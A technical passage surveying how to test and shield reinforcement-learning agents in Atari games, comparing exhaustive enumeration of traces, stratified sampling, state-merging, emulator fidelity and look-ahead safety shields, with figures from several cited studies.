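Among agents with different sets of moves, the one with the largest set, which included pressing up and down, failed about 38% of the basic tests. The agent that could only run and jump to the right failed 10%. Starting near the boundary states exposed violations at two of them that the basic tests had missed. The search took minutes on a laptop, while training the agents had taken days on a cluster.

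The 38% is the failure rate when a tester places the agent in a dangerous position, which the agent might never reach by itself. Calculating the failure rate in ordinary play would also require the probability of reaching each boundary state. Enumeration, by contrast, covers everything the agent does from the listed starts but nothing else. An agent could pass a complete enumeration and still fail many of the Mario tests, which would show that it avoids dangerous positions but handles them badly when placed in them.

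Ten runs without a failure at a boundary state are also weak evidence, since the 95% upper bound on the failure rate there is still 26%. The tests cover only boundary states along one route through the level, and the search that found them used only two moves. An agent that can also move left might easily escape a position where the search found no way out.

The search handles random outcomes by repeating each action. If the least likely outcome has probability p, reaching confidence c takes log(1 − c)/log(1 − p) repetitions. With p = 0.1 and c = 90%, this gives 22 repetitions. The calculation covers only one outcome of one action, although Tappler and colleagues describe it as 90% confidence of visiting any reachable state. If a path to a state requires ten such outcomes in a row, the search has a chance of about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of reaching the state along that path. For a four-frame sticky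 action, whose rarest outcome has a probability of 1/256, the formula gives 589 repetitions. A tester who can force the outcomes covers all of them in five executions.

As in the Atari study, their agents with higher average reward tended to have fewer failures (the correlation was −0.7). Among the agents with little training, however, the safest one earned the least reward.

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call exhaustive testing of such agents "impossible" because there are too many states and each run is resource-intensive. The claim is reasonable for the random environments they have in mind, which have no list of outcomes, but not for the Atari study, which had only 30 runs to check for each agent and game. Their alternative, STARLA, uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters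 the most promising candidates.

STARLA's candidates are recorded episodes. It favours those with a low reward, those in which the agent chose actions with low certainty, and those that a separate machine-learning model predicts are likely to contain a failure. It creates new candidates by crossover and mutation. Crossover cuts two episodes at points where the agent gave each action nearly the same value in both, then joins the start of one to the end of the other. Mutation slightly changes one state, for example by moving an object, and has the agent continue from there. After at most ten generations, STARLA runs the best candidates to check which ones fail.

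Joining episodes in this way is much less strict than merging identical full states. Two situations in which the agent expects the same rewards can have quite different futures, so a joined episode may be impossible, which is why the final check is necessary.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested STARLA on two small control problems. In Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and fails if the cart runs off its track. In their version of Mountain Car, the agent drives a weak car out of a valley and fails if the car crosses the left edge. They compared STARLA with random testing for the same number of executed episodes, once excluding the initial random episodes from the count and once including them.

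| Problem | Initial episodes | Episodes executed | Failures, STARLA | Failures, random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | Free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Cart-Pole | Counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 |
| Mountain Car | Free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |
| Mountain Car | Counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

STARLA found 11% to 32% more failing episodes than random testing, and the differences were statistically significant. But under random testing, the agents already failed in a third of Cart-Pole episodes and about one in eight Mountain Car episodes, so a tester would typically see the first failure within a few episodes. Guided search should help most when failures are rare, and these agents failed too often to test that.

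Some of the failures also might not occur in real play. During the final check, if the agent chose a different action from the one in the candidate episode, the program showed it the recorded state instead of the actual one so that it would follow the episode. Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that the two states were usually very similar and that real sensors are imprecise anyway. That argument is reasonable for a robot with a camera, but an agent in an emulator receives exact input, so a tester would have to reproduce each failure without substituting states before counting it.

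These methods are hard to compare with enumeration because, as Marzari and colleagues report in their 2026 survey, there are still no standard benchmarks for checking whole runs. They also list rare failures over long runs as an open problem, because worst-case methods either miss them or greatly exaggerate them.

### Enumerating the starts and sampling the rest

When a game has both random starts and sticky actions, a tester can still list every start and sample only the sticky actions. In this mixed design, known as stratified sampling, the tester plays m episodes from each start. If the v starts are equally likely, the estimated failure rate is the average of the rates p₁, …, pᵥ measured from each start.

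This is never less precise than drawing the starts at random. If p is the overall failure rate, vm random episodes give an estimate with variance p(1 − p)/(vm). Playing every start equally often reduces this by

(1/(vm)) × (1/v) Σ (pᵢ − p)²,

which is the part of the variance that comes from differences between the starts. If all starts are equally risky, the tester gains nothing. If each start either always fails or never does, the remaining variance is zero, and one episode per start gives the exact answer.

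Suppose an agent fails 80% of the time from three of its 30 starting states and 2% of the time from the other 27, for an overall failure rate of 9.8%. Estimating that rate from 300 episodes with random starts gives a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, while running ten episodes from each start gives 1.1. The tester would need nearly 800 episodes with random starts to get the same precision.

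If an agent plays 34 episodes from each of 30 starts and all 1,020 are clean, the usual bound still puts the overall failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This design tests every start, but it doesn't certify any single one, because 34 clean episodes only bound the failure rate from that start below 8.4%.

Each episode needs a different random seed, since otherwise all m episodes from the same start would be identical. The tester should record the seeds so that anyone can reproduce a failure.

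Sampling can also come before enumeration. The tester plays ordinary episodes until the agent reaches a dangerous place, then saves the state and enumerates the next few random events exactly. Suppose half of all games lead to the pit from the earlier example, where the agent falls with probability 1/16. An ordinary episode records only whether the agent fell. With enumeration at the edge of the pit, each game that gets there contributes the exact value 1/16, and the only remaining uncertainty is how often games get there. The variance per game falls from 31/1024 to 1/1024, so 100 games with enumeration estimate the probability of a fall as precisely as 3,100 without it. However, the tester has to recognise the dangerous place in advance, and can find failures elsewhere in the game only through ordinary sampling.

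## How fast the number of traces grows, and what a bound leaves out

A program can enumerate the possible outcomes of the next few random events from one dangerous state in seconds. If it continues to the end of the game, each further branch point multiplies the work, and an episode with sticky actions can have hundreds of branch points. A tester who can't explore the whole tree has to decide which part to leave out.

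### The size of one episode

When only the start is random, the 30 five-minute runs take 90 seconds at the 6,000 frames a second that Bellemare and colleagues reported for ALE in 2012, not counting the network's computing time. This time is proportional to the number of starts and the length of the episode, so doubling both raises it to six minutes.

Suppose instead that the game has sticky actions and the agent changes its action at 1,000 of the episode's 4,500 decisions, or about once every 0.3 seconds. Each change has five possible outcomes, so a single start leads to 5¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁹⁹, traces. A computer that had finished a billion traces every second since the Big Bang would have covered all the possibilities for the first 38 action changes, about 11 seconds of play.

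The figure of 1,000 changes is an assumption. A real agent would change its action more often on some traces than on others, partly in response to the delays. But the exact number hardly matters, because an agent that changed its action only once every three seconds would still produce about 10⁷⁰ traces.

### Stopping after a fixed time

The simplest bound is depth. Eight action changes give 5⁸ = 390,625 traces and nine give about two million, so a budget of a million traces covers eight changes, or 2.4 seconds of play. With snapshots, exploring all eight changes takes 8.8 million frames, or 24 minutes of emulation at the 2012 speed. Every fivefold increase in computing power adds one change, or 0.3 seconds.

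If the search finds no unsafe state, the agent can't violate the property in the first 2.4 seconds after that start, whatever delays occur. The result doesn't cover the remaining 297.6 seconds, and some properties can't be violated in the first 2.4 seconds at all. In Bowling, the ball rolls for hundreds of frames, so a search that stops after 144 frames would pass every agent on Bowling:no-hit, including one that always misses.

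A tester can also search from many points in the game. The program plays one run without delays, saves a snapshot at each of the 1,000 action changes, and tries every combination of delays in the next four changes from each snapshot. The 1,000 searches take 14 million frames in total, or 39 minutes. They show whether any combination of delays in four consecutive changes can cause a violation within about 1.2 seconds, anywhere along that run. They miss failures that take longer to develop and failures in situations that the undelayed run never reaches.

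### Limiting the number of delays

The program can instead follow every run to the end but allow only a few delayed actions. With n changes and at most d delays, the number of traces is

Σ C(n, k) × 4ᵏ, for k from 0 to d,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k actions are delayed. The factor of 4 is there because each delayed action can lose one, two, three or all four of its frames. The table gives the results for n = 1,000. The times assume that the program restores a snapshot at the last delay instead of replaying the whole episode.

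| Delays allowed | Traces | Emulation at 6,000 frames a second | Probability covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 seconds | 1 × 10⁻¹²⁵ |
| Up to 1 | 4,001 | 1.7 hours | 4 × 10⁻¹²³ |
| Up to 2 | 8.0 million | 93 days | 6 × 10⁻¹²¹ |
| Up to 3 | 10.6 billion | 250 years | 7 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ |

The probabilities are so small because each change has a 25% chance of a delay. An average episode has 250 delays, with a standard deviation of about 14, so an episode with only two delays almost never happens. A search of eight million traces that found no failure would therefore give no useful limit on the failure rate.

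The search can still help a tester understand an agent. If a single late action can kill the agent, the tester can find which action it is, and how late it has to be, from the 4,001 traces with at most one delay. Those traces will never occur in normal play, but in games with hundreds of other delays the agent may well face the same local situation, such as a late jump at the edge of a pit.

Limiting the number of delays works much better when delays are rare. If the repeat probability were 0.001 per frame instead of 0.25, an episode would have one delay on average, and the same eight million traces would cover 92% of the probability. Nearly all delays would last a single frame. Ignoring longer ones would reduce the search to about 500,000 traces, or six days of emulation, and lower coverage by less than 0.1 percentage points.

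### Stopping when the budget runs out

If a tester lets a depth-first search run for a day, the resulting sample is very lopsided, because the search works backwards from the end of the first trace. After a million traces, it has varied only the last eight or nine action changes of the episode, and all the earlier actions took effect on time in every trace. Together, these traces cover about 10⁻¹²⁴ of the total probability.

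Exploring the most likely traces first would improve this only slightly. The most likely trace, the one without delays, has a probability of 0.75¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹²⁵, so a million traces can't cover more than about 10⁻¹¹⁹ of the total probability. Covering half of it would take more than 10³²⁰ traces.

After a partial search, the tester can calculate exact bounds on the true failure rate. If the finished traces have total probability Q, and those that failed have total probability F, the true rate lies between F and F + (1 − Q). With sticky actions at the usual setting and no failures found, this interval runs from 0 to almost 1. The tester cannot assume that the unvisited traces resemble the visited ones, because the program did not choose the visited ones at random.

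The tester has to sample the unvisited part to learn about it. If n random episodes from that part contain no failure, the failure rate there is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the overall rate is at most F + (1 − Q) × 3/n. In the example with rare delays, Q is 0.92, and 300 episodes without a failure from the remaining 8% would reduce the bound to 0.08%.

However, the tester could get the same bound without any enumeration. Only about one ordinary episode in 12 has more than two delays, so collecting 300 such episodes means running about 3,750 and discarding the rest. If all 3,750 are clean, they give a bound of 0.08% by themselves. The enumeration improves the bound only if the tester can directly generate episodes with more than two delays, for example by forcing at least three delays with the right probabilities.

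### Many traces or much probability

A shorter stretch of play shows how little the number of traces reveals about their probability. Ten action changes have 9,765,625 traces:

| Delayed actions | Traces | Share of traces | Share of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 761 | 0.008% | 53% |
| 3 to 9 | 8,716,288 | 89.3% | 47% |
| All 10 | 1,048,576 | 10.7% | 0.0001% |

The 761 traces in the first row account for more than half of all games, but a program could skip them and still explore 99.99% of all traces.

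For a failure rate, only a trace's probability matters, so the tester should explore the most likely traces first. This assumes the probabilities are right, which they are in ALE because the repeat probability is a software setting. Giacobbe and colleagues describe sticky actions as mimicking a human player's imperfect timing, but nobody derived the repeat probability of 0.25 from a particular player or joystick. If a worn joystick repeated inputs 90% of the time, the traces with ten delays would account for about 35% of the probability.

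Unlikely traces also matter when someone needs to know that a failure is impossible, or when an opponent can choose the events. An opponent will pick a sequence of delays that makes the agent fail, however rarely it would occur by chance. In these cases, a bound such as "any delays in the first eight changes" or "any two delays in the whole game" is more useful than "a million traces", because it describes a set of events that the agent can withstand.

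### How merging changes the sum

All these numbers apply when the program explores every trace separately. If it merges traces that reach the same full state, the work depends on the number of distinct full states instead. With at most w of these at each of T steps, the program explores at most w × T states, however many traces pass through them.

If w is 1,000, the five-minute episode has at most 4.5 million states at its decision points. If the agent changes its action in the same proportion of states as before, exploring them takes about 8.5 million four-frame executions, or 34 million frames. Emulating those frames takes an hour and a half at the 2012 speed. The result covers all 10⁶⁹⁹ traces and includes the exact failure probability.

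Whether w stays small depends on what the game and the agent retain from each delay. If a delay has no lasting effect, as when the chicken in Freeway waits at the same kerb either way, the traces soon merge and w may stay constant. If the game retains only a running total, such as the number of frames the agent has lost so far, there are at most 4n + 1 different totals after n changes, or about two million states in total over 1,000 changes. But if every delay has a different permanent effect, as when a late move in Breakout changes which block the ball destroys, w can multiply with each change and merging does little to reduce the work.

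### How fast states multiply in practice

Two studies have counted the distinct states in real Atari games. Both explored every action a player could take, rather than only those one trained agent would choose, so neither measures w directly.

Nelson (2021), in *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games*, enumerated the first million distinct states in each of 103 games. The branching factor b is the average number of new states that follow from each state. Nelson estimated it from the total number of states s reached by frame f, using

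s ≈ 1 + b + b² + … + bᶠ.

The median b was 1.19, although a player has between 3 and 18 actions to choose from on each frame. In 79 of the 103 games, b was below 2. Nelson gives two reasons for these low values. Different inputs often lead to the same state, as when a Tetris player rotates a piece twice in either direction. Games also sometimes ignore inputs, for example during a jump in Q\*bert.

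Even a small branching factor makes the number of states grow quickly. A game with a branching factor of 1.19 reaches a million states after about 70 frames, just over a second of play. Freeway, at 1.02, takes between seven and eleven seconds. Haunted House has the highest branching factor, 7.70, and takes about seven frames.

These rates can't continue for a whole episode. At a factor of 1.19 per frame, five minutes of play would produce about 10¹³⁶⁰ states, but the console's memory can be in only about 10³⁰⁸ states. Nelson's numbers therefore describe only the opening of each game.

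Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, followed some games for much longer. To study why deep reinforcement learning succeeds in some games and fails in others, they built complete tables of states, with the reward and next state for every action. They made 67 tables for Atari games, each covering 10 to 200 steps, and abandoned any table that exceeded 100 million states. To follow the games for that long, they ended each game at the first lost life and, in all but one game, let the player choose a new action only every 30 frames, or twice a second.

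The table compares the two studies for six games, using the longest model that Laidlaw and colleagues list for each.

| Game | Actions | Branching factor (Nelson) | Length of model (Laidlaw and colleagues) | States in model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 3 | 1.02 | 100 seconds | 633,000 |
| Breakout | 4 | 1.30 | 100 seconds | 139,000 |
| Pong | 6 | 1.06 | 50 seconds | 34.6 million |
| Kangaroo | 18 | 1.04 | 15 seconds | 5.8 million |
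| Enduro | 9 | 2.66 | 5 seconds | 25.4 million |
| Road Runner | 18 | 3.17 | 5 seconds | 23.7 million |

In Freeway, 200 steps allow 3²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵, sequences of actions, but merging those that reach the same state leaves only 633,000 states. Doubling the length from 100 to 200 steps multiplied the number of states by about four, so the growth was roughly quadratic. If the number of states in a game kept growing like this for 600 steps, or five minutes, it would reach about six million. Enumerating that many states would be feasible even without fixing the policy.

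Pong is much less favourable. The number of states grew twelvefold between 70 and 100 steps. At that rate, there would be around 10²⁵ states after five minutes, though this extrapolation is very rough.

The early branching factor does not reliably predict later growth. The number of states grows faster at first in Breakout than in Pong, but Breakout has far fewer states in a model twice as long, probably because many action sequences soon lose the ball and end the game. A tester planning an enumeration should therefore run it for several lengths and measure how the number of states grows, instead of extrapolating from the first second.

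For the frames they cover, Nelson's counts give an upper limit on the number of emulator states that a fixed agent with sticky actions can reach by a given frame, because a player could have entered any sequence of delayed and undelayed actions. Several full states can still share one emulator state if their frame stacks differ. The counts by Laidlaw and colleagues don't give such a limit, because their player could change the input only every 30 frames, while a sticky action can change it on any frame. A trained agent uses only a small part of what a player could do, so its w may be far smaller than either study suggests.

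Laidlaw and colleagues report that the simulator's full state takes 10 to 12 kilobytes, so storing 100 million states would take over a terabyte. Even with heavy compression, they used up to 500 gigabytes of memory. The largest models took around five days to build and analyse. Checking an agent with a frame stack would add about 28 kilobytes per state before compression.

### Which states count as identical

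The number of states also depends on what the program compares when it checks whether two states are the same. Machado and colleagues called the console's memory the real state of the emulator. Nelson argues this is correct for the 98 games in ALE that use a joystick but not for the six that use paddles: Backgammon, Blackjack, Breakout, Casino, Kaboom and Pong. ALE keeps a paddle's position outside that memory, and its public interface did not provide it.

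A program that compares only the memory may therefore wrongly merge two moments in Pong that have different paddle positions. ALE's saved states avoid this error because they contain everything, including the frame number. Like a step counter, the frame number still lets traces merge if they reach the same situation on the same frame, which is all the w × T calculation requires.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that saved states also contain unnecessary data, which left many duplicates in their tables. They merged two states if both had the same screen, the same reward for each action and the same next state for each action, and repeated this until no duplicates remained. Merged states therefore lead to the same screens and rewards when the same actions follow. The program can apply this test only after it has explored the states, so merging makes the finished table smaller but doesn't reduce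 the amount of emulation.

Comparing screens alone would be quicker but unsafe. Bandres, Bonet and Geffner (2018), in *Planning with Pixels in (Almost) Real Time*, point out that different memory states can produce the same screen. They instead used screens to decide which states to discard when searching for high-scoring actions. Their method keeps a state only if its screen shows some feature for the first time, such as a certain colour in a certain area or two colours at a certain distance. There are 20,598,848 such features, so the basic version of the search expands at most that many states.

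A tester could apply the same rule to the random outcomes of a fixed agent. The search would then use its limited budget on situations that look different, instead of on variations of the last few seconds. But a discarded state may be the only one that leads to a violation, so the search can help find failures but can't rule them out.

An enumeration also relies on the emulator giving the same result every time. Nelson tested this on a version of ALE patched to make it more deterministic, counting the first 10,000 states of each game with two search methods that should find exactly the same states. The two methods agreed in 93 of the 103 games. In the other ten, the estimated branching factor differed considerably for Pitfall II (5.04 and 6.48) and Space War (3.85 and 4.49), and by less than 0.1 for the remaining eight, which included Freeway, Seaquest and Assault. A single missing state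 can invalidate a claim that no violation exists, even though differences this small hardly affect an average.

Two other games, Klax and TronDead, started in a state that no action could change, apparently because the emulator had not yet set up the memory. An exhaustive search of either game would have finished immediately, having found one state and no violations. Nelson got TronDead to work by sending one no-op first but left Klax out.

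### Faster emulators and whether their results carry over

Emulators have become much faster since 2012, but this lets a program search only slightly deeper in an unmerged tree. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) reports about 3.1 million steps a second on a graphics processor, roughly 500 times the speed of ALE in 2012 if each step is one frame. In the same computing time, the program would get about four action changes further, or 1.2 seconds of play.

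The gain is much larger when merging keeps the number of states small. The 34 million frames in the example with w = 1,000 would take 11 seconds instead of an hour and a half, again without the network. A graphics processor reaches such speeds only by running many games at once. The merged search has up to 1,000 states to advance together at each step, while checking 30 random starts gives the processor much less to run in parallel. With a single game on an ordinary processor, the same software runs only 1,178 steps a second.

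A faster version of a game is useful only if it behaves like the game the agent plays. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote the logic of more than 45 Atari games by hand for graphics processors, in what appears to be a continuation of the JAXAtari collection. On 15 games, their version runs at least a million steps a second, while ALE's own parallel interface reaches at most 360,000. Each game state is a single object containing all the game's variables and its random-number key, which makes snapshots convenient.

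But Delfosse and colleagues designed it to provide games that are as hard to learn as the originals and reward the same behaviour, "not as a drop-in emulator replacement". They checked this by comparing learning curves and having people play both versions side by side. Two games can pass these checks and still differ by a pixel or a frame, which is enough to change whether a car hits the chicken.

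They also warn that small differences between simulators prevent agents from transferring directly between them. A tester would therefore probably have to train a new agent in JAXtari, and the result would apply only to that agent in that version of the game.

Maier and colleagues took the opposite approach and emulated the console, so their software runs the original game code. They wrote one version in the programming language Julia and another in JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing. The JAX version is confusingly also called JAXTARI. They compared both versions with xitari, the emulator used for the original DQN agent, and report identical memory and screens in all 64 games tested.

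This is much better evidence for transferring a result, but it still comes from tests. The comparison covers only the inputs that Maier and colleagues ran, and an exhaustive search may try untested combinations. Their proof of exactness shows only that the version of their emulator used for calculating gradients produces the same output as their ordinary version. An agent trained on current ALE also plays on a different emulator from xitari, although both derive from Stella.

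A tester can search for violations with the fast emulator and confirm them on the original, ALE. Replaying a failed five-minute trace on ALE takes about three seconds, and if the violation occurs there too, the fast emulator's accuracy no longer matters. Confirming a search that found no violations is harder, because the tester would have to repeat the whole search on ALE. Replaying a random sample of the clean traces and comparing the full state at every frame can only put an upper bound on how often the two emulators disagree.

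## Limited look-ahead as a safety shield

When enumeration finds a violation, developers can retrain the agent, or they can leave it unchanged and add a shield, a component that overrides any action that would lead to an unsafe state. An emulator makes shielding easy because a program can try an action, check the result and undo the action. Giacobbe and colleagues built a shield that works this way and called it a bounded-prescience shield because it looks only a fixed number of steps, H, ahead.

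### How the shield chooses an action

At each decision, the program takes these steps:

1. It saves the full state, including the agent's memory.
2. It simulates the next H steps with the agent making its own choices.
3. If no unsafe state appears, it restores the saved state and plays the agent's first choice in the real game.
4. If an unsafe state appears, it rolls back and tries other actions. Among the actions that begin at least one safe path of H steps, it plays the one the agent prefers most.
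5. If no action begins a safe path, it plays the agent's original choice.

The agent's network already scores every action, so the shield gets the order of preference without any extra training.

In step 4, the shield often keeps the agent's first choice. Suppose an agent is running towards a pit and would fall in on the fifth step. Running for four steps and then jumping is safe, so the shield lets the agent keep running. It forces a jump only at the last moment when jumping still works, which interferes with the agent as little as possible but leaves no margin for error.

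### All continuations or at least one

Giacobbe and colleagues state the rule in two inconsistent ways. In the full paper's introduction and the conference abstract, they write that the shield chooses an action "whose traces are all labelled as safe". The paper's formal definition and description of the algorithm require only one safe path. They also use this second version on their poster, where the shield changes an action that "unavoidably leads to unsafe state".

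A simplified version of Assault shows the difference. The gun can safely fire once more, but a second shot will overheat it, and it won't cool down within the next few steps. The agent prefers to fire, and the shield looks two steps ahead.

| First action | Second action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Fire | Overheats |
| Fire | Wait | Safe |
| Wait | Fire | Safe |
| Wait | Wait | Safe |

If one safe continuation is enough, the agent may fire now, and the shield will make it wait afterwards. If all continuations must be safe, the agent has to wait now, because firing could lead to a second shot.

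With three steps of look-ahead, the stricter rule rejects both actions, because even waiting now could lead to two shots in a row. If the shield then falls back on the agent's original choice, the agent fires. The rule rejects both actions again at the next decision, so the agent fires again and the gun overheats. The rule that requires only one safe path would have made the agent wait. That rule makes more sense for this shield, which also controls the later actions and can keep the agent on the safe path it found.

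### The cost of looking ahead

With n actions, there are up to nᴴ paths of H steps. For 18 actions and H = 5, a single decision has up to 18⁵ = 1,889,568 paths. Exploring them all with snapshots takes about two million steps, or five and a half minutes at ALE's 2012 speed if each step is one frame.

The program usually needs far less computation. While the agent's own path is safe, it simulates only five steps. Giacobbe and colleagues note that unsafe states are relatively rare, so when the program needs an alternative, it can usually find one quickly. It also stores unsafe paths from one decision to the next. Merging identical states could reduce the computation further.

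The program has to search every path only when none is safe, because it can't rule out a safe path until it has tried them all. The shield is therefore slowest when it cannot help, and it then plays the agent's original choice.

### Results with five steps

Giacobbe and colleagues tested the shield with H = 5 on DQN and IQN, using the same 30 starts as before. Both agents satisfied every shallow property, the kind that only recent actions can violate, in all 30 runs. According to the paper's introduction, three steps were already enough for the simple properties. The poster gives the share of safe runs averaged over all the agents:

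| Shallow property | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Assault:overheat | 86% | 100% |
| DoubleDunk:out-of-bounds | 20% | 100% |
| Gravitar:fuel | 5% | 100% |
| Seaquest:early-surface | 40% | 100% |

A shielded agent is still deterministic, so the 30 runs again cover every run possible under the study's conditions. They show that the shielded agents cannot violate these properties from those starts within five minutes. Five steps of look-ahead could not guarantee this without checking every run.

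The shield helped much less with the other properties, and DQN and IQN still failed many of them in every run. On the poster, the number of properties that no agent satisfied fell only from 24 to 22 out of 42, while the number that all six satisfied rose from four to nine. Most runs had already satisfied the difficult properties that the shield fixed. The full paper's conclusion that the shield makes all agents safer "across all games" is too strong.

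The shield may have reduced violations in some of these failures without the results showing it, because the study counts a run with one violation the same as a run with a hundred. Suppose a driver in Enduro would hit 100 cars in a run, and the shield has a 95% chance of preventing each collision. It would prevent about 95 of them, but fewer than one run in 100 would be free of collisions.

### Dangers beyond the bound

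A shield that looks H steps ahead lets the agent enter a state that has a safe path of H steps but none of H + 1. By the time the shield can detect the danger, every path leads to a violation. He, León and Belardinelli (2021) point out in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* that this can happen whenever the violation comes more than H steps after the action that caused it. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a robot that can look two squares ahead. It steps onto a conveyor belt because the acid at the far end is more than two squares away, and the belt carries it into the acid.

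In a deterministic game, a short look-ahead of H steps is enough if every state with a safe path of H − 1 steps also has one of H steps. If the current state has a safe path of H steps, the shield plays an action that begins one, which leaves a safe path of H − 1 steps from the next state. By the condition, that state also has a safe path of H steps, so the shield can do the same at every later step. Assault meets this condition for overheating because the player can always stop firing.

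Five steps of look-ahead are too few for Bowling:no-hit. The player releases the ball hundreds of frames before it misses the pins, but five steps last only a twelfth of a second at one frame per step, or a third of a second at four. By the time the shield's look-ahead reaches the miss, the player has long since released the ball.

An exhaustive search 200 frames ahead would cover up to 18²⁰⁰ (about 10²⁵¹) paths. A smaller search could change only the next action and let the agent choose the rest, which takes 18 × 200 = 3,600 frames, or 0.6 seconds of emulation at the 2012 speed. Any safe path it finds is real, but it misses those that require two or more changes to the agent's choices.

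### When the outcome is random

If the game has sticky actions, the agent cannot choose whether its action takes effect on time, so one safe path is not enough. The shield must find at least one action that leaves a safe way to continue after every random outcome.

With 18 actions and five outcomes each, there are 90 possibilities per step and up to 90⁵, or about 5.9 billion, paths over five steps. Exploring them for one decision would take about 46 days of emulation at the 2012 speed, with four frames per step. Some of these paths are duplicates because the default v5 settings allow only 69 different four-frame sequences, but the remaining 69⁵, or about 1.6 billion, paths would still take 12 days. Checking the agent's own choices also takes more computation, since they lead to 5⁵ = 3,125 paths instead of one if the agent changes its action at all five steps.

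A strict shield may also reject every action. In the earlier pit example, an agent with two frames left to jump still falls with probability 1/16, because the game may repeat "run" both times. The probability drops to 1/64 with three frames left and 1/256 with four, but it never reaches zero.

The practical solution is to allow a small risk. Let u₀(s) be 1 if state s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. For a longer look-ahead, uₕ(s) is 1 if s is unsafe, 0 if the game has ended safely, and otherwise

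uₕ(s) = minₐ Σₑ p(e) uₕ₋₁(s′),

where e is a random outcome with probability p(e), and s′ is the state that follows action a and outcome e. This gives the lowest achievable probability of a violation within h steps. A shield that accepts a 1% risk would have to start the jump at least four frames before the edge, if jumping that early still clears the pit.

The simulation must also draw its own random numbers. If it reused the real game's, the shield could avoid delays that nobody could have predicted, and its test results would look better than they should.

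### Shields built in advance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) avoids limited look-ahead by computing the shield before the agent starts. The method needs a precise safety requirement and an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that includes everything relevant to safety. It combines the two into a game in which the agent chooses actions and the environment responds in any way the model allows.

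The program then finds the states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The standard method starts with all the safe states and removes any in which every action might lead outside the set. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. During play, the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the agent inside the remaining set.

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow. An open valve lets in one or two litres a second, there may be no outflow, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it could therefore add six litres before it can close, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. A shield with a two-second look-ahead would allow the valve to open at 95 litres, since the level could reach only 99 in that time, but the tank could overflow a second later.

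This method also covers every random outcome that the model includes. The game for the water tank has only 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a shield on Seaquest that required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and forbade surfacing without a diver while there was still enough oxygen. The shielded agent never violated these rules during learning and performed as well as the unshielded one. But someone had to write a model of how depth, oxygen and divers affect safety, and the shield read these values from the simulator. The guarantee holds only while the game's behavior fits the model. Writing such a model for every property in the Atari study would be a lot of work.

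### Shields that learn their own model

An emulator shield needs a copy of the environment while the agent is running, which a robot in a real building doesn't have. He et al. replace the emulator with a world model, a neural network that learns from experience to predict what will happen next. They also predict whether each future state is unsafe. Before each action, the shield samples several predicted futures in which the agent mostly follows its usual policy. If too many contain an unsafe state, the shield checks other actions, and if it finds no safe one, it picks an action at random.

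They compared this with a bounded-prescience shield in two small environments. In one, the agent crosses a grid with forbidden squares. In the other, it drives towards a cliff, and the controls repeat the previous action with a set probability. The table gives the average number of violations per test episode.

| Test | No shield | Bounded prescience | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed layout | 2.25 | 0 | 0.30 |
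| Grid, generated layouts | 33.7 | 0 | 4.50 |
| Cliff, 10% repeats | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cliff, 50% repeats | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

In the deterministic grid, the exact shield prevented every violation during both training and testing. It also earned less reward, averaging 1,938 on the generated layouts, compared with 8,084 for the learned shield and 6,825 for no shield. The learned shield had to encounter danger before it could detect it, and its agents committed about 1,260 violations while training on the fixed grid.

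The two shields' results in the last row are too close to rank, given the large variation between episodes. The bounded-prescience shield failed occasionally even though it tried 1,024 paths at every step. That number equals 4⁵, so it may have tried one path for each five-step sequence of the four available accelerations. If so, it tested each sequence against only one set of random repeats. Covering every set for every sequence would have taken up to 8⁵ = 32,768 paths.

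A longer look-ahead does not necessarily improve a learned shield. In slides for a talk of the same title, He and Gonzalez Leon list compounding errors as a drawback, because each predicted step builds on the mistakes of the previous one. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore predict only 15 steps and use another network, called a safety critic, to estimate the danger after that. This extends the look-ahead to 30 steps, or two seconds of play.

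Before each action, the shield samples 512 predicted futures and lets the agent act if it classifies at least 99% of them as safe, so up to five can be unsafe. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations takes over. The shield reduced violations during training by 27% in Assault, to 8,579, and by 69% in Seaquest, to 4,889. The best score rose from 34,753 to 57,504 in Assault and fell from 11,400 to 7,040 in Seaquest. Each result comes from a single training run.

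Goodall and Belardinelli also calculate how many samples are enough to estimate the risk accurately, but they assume that the model predicts the game correctly and leave the effect of model errors to future work. Even with a perfect model, their settings are meant only to keep the risk of a violation within the two-second look-ahead below 10%, and a five-minute game contains 150 such periods.

### Choosing among simulated futures

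A program can also use snapshots to help an agent score more points. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (Admoni, Ziser and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents whose networks cannot be retrained. At regular intervals, the program saves the game and lets the agent play seven continuations of 20 steps each. It then picks the most promising continuation and carries on from its last state. A shield, by contrast, goes back to the saved state and plays only the first action.

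In the survival game Craftax, at medium difficulty, this raised the average score by 12.8%, from 32.09 to 36.21. Most of the gain came from luck rather than better decisions. At 84.9% of the branching points, all seven continuations began with the same action, and the program was mainly choosing the one with the most favorable random events. When Admoni and colleagues gave all seven the same random events, the average score was 31.53, slightly below the score without branching. They calculate that a method that keeps only the best first action would capture 10.6% of the gain within the simulated steps.

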